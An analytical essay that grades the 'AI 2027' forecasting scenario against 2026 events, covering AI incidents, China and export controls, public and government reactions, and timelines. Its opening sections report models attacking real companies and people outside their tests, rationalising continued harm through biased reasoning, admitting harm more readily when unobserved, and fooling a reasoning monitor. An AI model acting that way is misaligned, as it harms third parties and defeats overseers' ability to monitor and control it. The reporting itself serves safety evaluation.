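Better instructions would probably have prevented some attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its test. When Anthropic replayed parts of that incident and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. But in replays of the AISI incident, AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

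Errors in AISI's instructions also contributed to the agent going outside the test, because in some runs they led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But it also went outside the test in runs where it had everything it needed. A fuller test would give the same models many solvable and unsolvable versions of one task and compare how often they broke the rules on each kind.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, so it may have mistaken the internet for one. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

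Anthropic changed its view after several experiments. When it showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic also replayed the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When asked afterwards about possible harm, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit it if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

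If the model were making an honest mistake, it should not matter so much whether it has a task to finish. Anthropic calls the problem "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulations of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

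These experiments show that the behaviour was more than a misunderstanding, but they don't show that training rewarded it. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on. This is some evidence against direct reward, which we would expect to make such reasoning more common. Adding more training on good behaviour did reduce the rate. Anthropic found no single root cause.

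Stronger evidence would have to come from the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models and search their training records for similar behaviour. Ideally, developers would also retrain a model without the suspect data. If it stopped cheating, that would strongly support the scenario's explanation. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. It would be particularly useful to know whether this raised their scores.

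### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic's newer models misbehave less in tests, but still often. In a simulation with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. They may have learned to respect limits, or they may be better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation matters more. Similarly, Agent-3 in the scenario lies less often as its honesty training continues, but OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

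Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably settle the question. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads this reasoning to detect sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the malicious package because it also treated Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true. Another Anthropic system, which blocks harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

OpenAI's models did not improve in the same way. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the safeguards against hacking, but this time it simulated every action.

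OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

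## Were the predictions about China and export controls right?

*AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese state would be merging the country's AI research, and there is no public sign that this has happened. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the same team in August 2026, says that "China Wakes Up", the scenario's chapter on this, "has not yet happened". Chinese models trail American ones by roughly the predicted six months. China's computing power may also be close to the prediction, but the public evidence is too thin to be sure.

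### What the scenario predicted

In *AI 2027*, China has 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, or about 12% of the world's AI computing power. That is up from 1.5 million a year earlier, and a footnote explains where the increase comes from.

| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 910C | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Weaker Nvidia chips bought legally | 1 million | 250,000 |

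China's leaders respond to this shortage by making the companies cooperate. At first the companies only share ideas, but by the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres. The protected site at the Tianwan nuclear plant already has enough power for the world's largest single cluster of chips, though China needs at least another year to fill the site. The online summary of AI 2027 gives the site 10% of the world's computing power, but the full text implies about 5% in February 2027 if China's share of the total stays at 12%.

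### American export rules

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The scenario assumed that Chinese companies could legally buy only weaker ones, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet the export limits. But the policy changed several times. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, the month the scenario came out, and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

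In January 2026 the administration loosened the rules further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, began to review applications to sell China the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, buyers must prevent unauthorised remote use and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

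By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell about four times as many. An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so the approvals cover about 880,000 H100-equivalents, three and a half times the legal imports in the scenario.

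Actual sales were lower. Nvidia called its shipments "limited" and said in November that it had stopped them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries caused a separate dispute. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce parts of a broader set of chip rules from that January. A year later, BIS (2026) clarified that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have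 bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences in the year before the clarification, though officials disagreed about whether there had been a loophole.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026, BIS moved to stop this. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Inquisitr says the rule takes effect after 90 days, but ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says it took effect immediately.

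American policy was therefore looser for most of 2026 than the scenario assumed, and became stricter at the end of the year.

### Smuggling

The most prominent smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers. It bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and is accused of using subsidiaries to move hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. BIS issued its rule on remote access four days later.

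If the accusations are true, this one company could account for much or all of the 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in the scenario, depending on which chips it diverted and over how long. But the accusations are unproven, and they do not include a total for smuggling by others. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced tighter export safeguards on 30 November.

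### How much computing power does China have?

In August the authors still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share, but said they did not have a great sense of the true figure. The world had 15–20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate in Dean's compute forecast, 12% of it would have been 2.7–3.6 million by mid-2026. The scenario's figure of 3 million falls within that range, but the calculation assumes the 12% share and so cannot show whether it is right.

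Spending is a rough independent check. Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog. The largest American technology companies planned about $775 billion of capital spending, so the Chinese figure is about 8% of the combined total. China's share of spending on AI alone may be higher, because the American figure includes warehouses and offices. But China's share of one year's spending can differ a lot from its share of all the chips in use.

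The quality of Chinese chips is also uncertain. The scenario puts them about three years behind the best chips that American companies design and Taiwan makes. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind", but he was defending the government's export policy. The scenario also counts only chips inside China. Chinese companies have rented others abroad, so even an accurate count may understate the computing power available to them.

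### How far behind are Chinese models?

The authors called the predicted six-month lag "basically right" because they found a gap of four to seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They suspected that the true gap was longer than four months. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if the gap were four months, a Chinese developer should have had a similar model by mid-August. They did not think any Chinese developer had one.

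This argument may overstate the usual gap, because Mythos was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. A rival normally four months behind could take nine months to match it.

The gap may also be longer than it looks, because companies use their best models internally before announcing them, and the scenario compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, including unreleased ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, its authors thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a similar model for some months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before it was announced. Adding six weeks to the index's four to seven months gives about five and a half to eight and a half months, which still fits the prediction reasonably well. No grader seems to have published this adjustment.

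Many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights. The three-to-six-month lag in the "Situational Awareness" scorecard is also close to the scenario's figure for DeepCent.

American officials attribute some of China's progress to copying. A White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal leading AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Forkast describes a continuing debate about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The public evidence does not show how much Chinese developers have gained this way. Distillation requires access to the other model, and Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos. That may be one reason no Chinese equivalent had appeared by August.

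### Is centralisation late, or is China doing something else?

The authors said they were not experts on China but would probably have heard if the Communist Party had consolidated the country's AI projects. FutureSearch had noticed in April how little was known about China's activities. Its reviewer took this as evidence against China playing a major role in what happens next, but allowed that China might be doing things outsiders did not know about.

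The authors' own grades are consistent with a delay. The scenario reaches mid-2026 about 15 months after publication. The same events would happen in August 2026 at 90% of its pace, in December at 75%, and in January 2027 at 70%. The merger was therefore barely overdue when the authors graded it, and as of 5 December it is late only if events are moving at more than about 75% of the scenario's pace.

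DeepSeek's plans, however, suggest that the government is not about to merge it into a national research collective. DeepSeek has state-backed investors but is preparing to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange, probably in the second quarter of 2027, according to Forkast. A government planning such a merger would be unlikely to let the company sell shares to the public first. The state can also influence a company as an investor without merging it with its competitors.

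Chinese policy appears to focus on using scarce chips efficiently rather than gathering them in one place. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that export controls are pushing the government towards policies for using computing power more efficiently. Introl describes a network that spreads AI work across distant data centres, whereas the scenario concentrates new chips at Tianwan. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), experts who attended a Shanghai AI conference also describe an industry adapting to limited computing power.

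If Bessent is right about the weak demand for H200s, China is giving up some computing power now to build its own chip industry. That makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition than for one that expects AGI within a year or two, as China's leaders do in the scenario. The government also has less reason to force companies to merge while they remain only months behind their American rivals.

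Outsiders can't rule out that the merger has begun in secret, because in the scenario it starts with companies exchanging ideas, which they might not notice. They also can't tell from public sources what share of China's chips serves a joint project, or whether Chinese intelligence agencies are planning to steal a model's weights. The Tianwan site would be much harder to hide, because in the scenario it draws 2 GW by February 2027, about as much as all of OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025.

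On this evidence, as of 5 December 2026, China seems more likely to be taking a different course from the predicted one than to be following it late. This judgment is new, and it should change if DeepSeek abandons its share sale or the government starts directing companies' new chips to a shared site.

### Talks between the two governments

The scenario mentions no negotiations over AI between the United States and China in 2026. By February 2027 China has stolen Agent-2, the United States has retaliated with cyberattacks, and both countries are moving military forces around Taiwan.

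In reality, Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The official American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

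The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC afterwards the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

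The scenario therefore missed an important part of the relationship, but correctly predicted that the rivalry would continue. BIS issued its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. The September agreement provides for discussion and does not limit what either country can build. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

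## Did the public and governments react as predicted?

The American government intervened earlier and more openly than *AI 2027* predicted, while the public has been slower to treat AI as a leading national problem. By June 2026 the government had tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work and forced the company to withdraw two models, whereas in the scenario officials do not tighten their control over OpenBrain until February 2027. Few Americans name AI as the country's main problem, but most think it is advancing too quickly, and AI became an issue in the November 2026 elections.

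The verdicts in this table are new comparisons as of 5 December 2026, except the first, which the scenario's authors reached in August.

| Reaction in the scenario | Date in the scenario | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people see AI as a top national problem | By mid-2026 | No clear rise | Late |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | No such protest reported | Probably late; opposition took other forms |
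| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | July 2025 | More than a year early |
| The White House tightens its control of the leading company | February 2027 | June 2026 | Eight months early, by other means |
| AI companies ask for rules to slow development | July 2027 | September 2026 | Ten months early, and from leading companies |
| OpenBrain's net approval is −35% | July 2027 | Most polls about AI are negative | Not due yet |

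### The country's most important problem

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that in September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI. By comparison, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

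The figure was below 0.5% in six of the first seven months of the year, according to Gallup (2026). It was 1% in both August and September, but that could be chance. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July, and the sampling error on a 1% share in a sample of that size is almost one percentage point.

The scenario's authors called public salience their biggest predictive error. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake. They expected the Gallup figure to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it was still only 1% nine months later.

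A different kind of poll, by Blue Rose Research (2026), does show a change. In early 2026 it ranked AI only 29th out of 39 issues, but found that AI's importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. This is compatible with Gallup's result because Gallup's respondents give only about 1.3 answers each, so someone whose worry about AI has risen from twentieth place to fifth will still name something else. Someone who blames data centres for a higher electricity bill might also answer "the cost of living".

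Some forecasters expect the concern to arrive later. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 96 people collectively estimate that the figure will be 11.7% in January 2028. That would put AI roughly level with immigration today. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* goes further, arguing that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it played no part in the 2024 one.

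### What people think of AI

In *AI 2027*, 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain in July 2027, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. The company's net approval rating falls towards −40% in August.

Most polls about AI itself are already negative, though less so. Blue Rose Research found in January 2026 that 18% of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% were pessimistic, a net score of −21%. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years, 18% of answers were positive and 42% were negative, a net score of −24%. Another 32% expected equal amounts of good and harm.

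Public opinion of AI depends heavily on the question asked. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 49% of Americans had a favourable view of AI (57% of men and 41% of women), but people can like a tool they use every week and still worry about its effect on the country. Annenberg found that 57% expected AI to help medical research, while only 19% expected it to help the economy.

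None of these questions is about an AI company, so they can't show whether OpenBrain's predicted rating is realistic. The nearest measure is from Gallup (2026), which found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That is down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024, so trust is low but has not fallen steadily as AI has improved.

Americans agree more about the speed of development. In a July 2026 YouGov poll, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose "too quickly".

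### Protests, data centres and the elections

No anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington seems to have been reported by 5 December 2026, though one could still happen before the end of the month, as predicted. The protest was one of the scenario's more arbitrary details, and its absence would not show that people are content with AI. The most important other ways for opponents to act in 2026 were the congressional elections and local campaigns against data centres, and the scenario mentions neither.

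Data centres need land and a great deal of electricity, so they affect even people who never use AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that their electricity use was expected to at least double by 2030, and that they were becoming more contentious in local and state politics. Navigator Research found that people preferred an approach to building data centres that protects consumers from high costs and environmental damage. This suggests that much of the opposition concerns bills and local effects rather than the dangers in the scenario.

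Candidates of both parties campaigned on these electricity bills, as well as on job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027.

AI probably had little to do with the size of that victory. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favoured AI safety did well. State of AI Report's *Predictions* forecast that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 results. The published grade was "partial" because only the first part had happened, though the local races may justify some credit for the second.

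The public reaction therefore looks weak by the scenario's two measures but stronger in politics. Politicians can respond to an issue that few voters put first if many voters agree about it.

### Defence contracts

In the PDF edition of the scenario, the Department of Defense starts contracting OpenBrain directly in late 2026 for hacking, data analysis and research. The contract is public, but OpenBrain doesn't draw attention to it, and bureaucracy slows the military's use of the models. The authors were "not at all confident" about the legal form they chose for the contract.

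Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, three months after the scenario came out and at least 15 months before the scenario's date of "late 2026". FutureSearch quotes a version of the passage that it dates to early 2026, which would make the contract about six months early. The web version describes an expansion of existing contracts, so the first contract is not enough to show whether that version came true.

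The Pentagon also worked with more AI companies than in the scenario. AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that records AI forecasts and their outcomes, lists contracts with four AI companies and the introduction of GenAI.mil, a service meant for about three million defence staff. That counts somewhat against the predicted slow integration, although the access figure does not show how many staff use the service or what for.

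### The quarrel with Anthropic

The relationship with Anthropic broke down in February 2026, after the company refused to remove some limits on how the military could use its models. FutureSearch reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies connected to foreign adversaries, and that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. It says the Pentagon also threatened to make Anthropic remove the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence.

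Rita Lin, a federal judge, blocked the designation. She called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning the government had punished Anthropic for expressing disagreement. Meanwhile, OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused and expanded its own contract.

*AI 2027 Tracker* counts relations between the Pentagon and AI companies among the predictions that have come true early. This is reasonable for the contracts between them, but not for their quarrel.

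In the scenario, the government and OpenBrain grow closer because the Pentagon sees Agent-2's hacking ability as a critical advantage and OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the White House. The White House could stop OpenBrain's work or protect it from spies and regulation. When officials want more control, they add security requirements to the contract, and OpenBrain accepts them.

In February 2026 the government and Anthropic disagreed publicly about who should decide how the models were used, and the government tried to cut the company off. This departed from the partnership the scenario predicted, so giving the dispute a pace above 1 would wrongly suggest that events were moving quickly along the scenario's path.

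The government could also risk the quarrel because other companies sold similar models. In the scenario, the government depends increasingly on OpenBrain, and in August 2027 it considers using the Defense Production Act to seize weaker companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. FutureSearch counts the Pentagon's threat to use the same law against Anthropic, 18 months earlier, as a match. But the Pentagon wanted to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its models, not to combine the industry's computing power.

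FutureSearch has a stronger case that OpenAI is the closer match for OpenBrain, since OpenAI kept a cooperative relationship with the military. But OpenAI's expanded contract was not quiet, because it came during a public dispute over the same terms.

The court's role was also unexpected. A footnote in the scenario describes Congress and the courts as too slow, divided, deferential or uninformed to stop OpenBrain. It does not mention that a court might protect an AI company from the government.

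### Control over new models

In the scenario's February 2027 chapter, the White House puts OpenBrain "on a shorter leash" after China steals Agent-2. It adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, mainly to prevent further thefts.

The closest real event to the predictions came in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

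Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen the government remove a rival's products for almost three weeks has good reason to treat the government's requests as orders. Outsiders can't easily check how the system works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

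The intervention came eight months before the scenario's "shorter leash", and it let officials decide which models customers could use. In the scenario, OpenBrain has chosen not to release Agent-2, so officials worry instead about who might steal it.

The administration turned to a more cooperative approach on 29 September, when President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. It is too early to know whether the companies will comply or what the auditors will be allowed to see.

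The accord's name could mislead someone grading the scenario's predictions. In the scenario, some officials are discussing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by May 2027. But the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the term alone is not evidence that officials expect what the scenario describes.

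The scenario also ranks AI fifth among the administration's priorities before February 2027, when it rises to second. Nobody outside the White House can check the real ranking, but an executive order, a forced withdrawal and an accord signed by the president, all within four months, suggest that AI was already receiving a lot of attention.

### State laws

The scenario mentions state legislation only in a footnote, where the White House might override it to help OpenBrain. In reality, three large states have passed laws aimed at the companies that build the most advanced models.

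| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). At Anthropic's October rate of $81 billion a year, that is about six minutes of revenue, so the fine is unlikely to deter a company of that size. The reports may matter more, because they give officials information that OpenBrain shares with only a few people in the scenario. Illinois was the first state to require annual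 independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

### Calls for a slower pace

In the scenario's July 2027 chapter, the companies trailing OpenBrain can no longer compete, so they ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. They fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support.

The real calls came earlier than in the scenario and from different people. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nothing similar happens in the scenario, where officials fear that AI safety sympathisers could become whistleblowers.

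Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

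Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, introducing a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI. It has not become law. The elections made strong AI legislation much more likely, according to Transformer, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The weaker companies in the scenario have that motive. Anthropic could benefit too, since testing and paperwork cost a small rival proportionately more than a company with billions in revenue. But the company with the strongest model would lose the most from the proposed wait, because it would gain the most from using that model to develop the next one.

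## What do the early results say about the later stages?

The early results are good evidence about how soon AI could automate AI research, much weaker evidence about whether progress would then keep accelerating, and almost no evidence about whether AI would take over. In November 2026 the scenario's authors said that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Other forecasters with the same evidence disagree about the date, and even more about what would follow.

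### Stretching the remaining dates

To improve its own forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the rest of the story will unfold at the pace measured so far:

real time since publication = scenario time since publication ÷ pace

In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in January 2027, about 21 months after April 2025, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, full coding automation would take about 32 months and arrive in December 2027.

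| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.6 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The AI Futures Project published similar dates for a pace of 0.65. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put full coding automation in mid-2027 at a pace of 0.75 and in early 2028 at a pace of 0.6. The other dates are new calculations.

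The projected date depends on which point in the scenario counts as full automation of coding. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, which becomes April 2028 if events move at 65% of the scenario's pace. This may be why Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a 65% pace meant 2028, whereas the February calculation had given late 2027.

The pace may not stay constant. Lifland told AXRP that companies have been buying chips and hiring researchers faster than they can sustain into the 2030s. The scenario reaches superintelligence before growth slows much, so it hardly had to allow for this, but a delayed version would run into the slowdown. When the project adjusted for the slowdown in February, the period from coding automation to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment left out any help from AI in designing better chips, which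 would shorten that period.

Lifland also gave a reason to expect delays in the early stages to carry over to later ones. The speed of both depends on how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power and research. If coding automation arrives late, companies are probably getting less capability than expected from these inputs, so going from there to superintelligence should take longer too.

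An average pace can hide a large error in the number that matters most. Scott Alexander's review of earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading, found that the forecasts were close on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, and 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient. Most of *AI 2027*'s figures for computing power have also held up, but its later dates depend more on how much AI speeds up research.

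Kokotajlo himself gives the stretched dates little weight. In August, they led him to move his forecast for coding automation only one month earlier. He had already reached similar dates from three other trends (uplift, revenue and time horizons), and he found the agreement striking. But the forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

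### How the authors' forecasts have changed

The forecasts cover several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI for research. AGI is harder still. The dates before November are medians.

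| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030, AGI in 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated Coder in early 2032, AGI in about 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April |
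| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

The forecasts moved later during 2025 partly because the team found a mistake. Its first model assumed that an uplift of 2 would make algorithms improve twice as fast. This ignored diminishing returns, which set in as the easy improvements run out. Correcting the mistake moved the forecasts later, independently of any real-world events.

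Progress in 2025 also ruled out some of the fastest possibilities. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but without the large jumps that very early dates seemed to require.

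The April 2026 revision came mainly from faster growth in time horizons and from better coding agents. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that AI would soon automate research. The forecasters gave this a little weight, because if company staff had held the opposite view, they would have taken it as a good reason to expect a longer wait.

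By far the largest revision came after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One used "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
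| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They also gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same evidence. METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else, and the other figures come largely from Anthropic and its staff. An error in that evidence would change several rows of the table.

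The result was also a failure for the project's model, which had treated so much acceleration by November as very unlikely, so it doesn't show that the model works. If the model is wrong, keeping only the few runs that match the result doesn't fix it. Those runs may reach the right speed for the wrong reason, and then their dates for 2027 would mean little. Keeping only the runs in which AI was also speeding up progress by a factor of just 1.2 in May makes the forecast later than February.

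Lifland had allowed for unknown errors before, in 2025, when he chose 2030 for a superhuman coder instead of the first model's estimate of December 2028. Missing a fast development should lead a forecaster to widen their range at both ends as well as move it earlier.

### Other forecasters

In April 2026, FutureSearch was much more cautious than the scenario's authors. Its reviewer moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, because all the obstacles that had made the company expect a long wait still seemed real.

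The METR report led many people to shorten their timelines further. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He thinks some people are overreacting and others are only now accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

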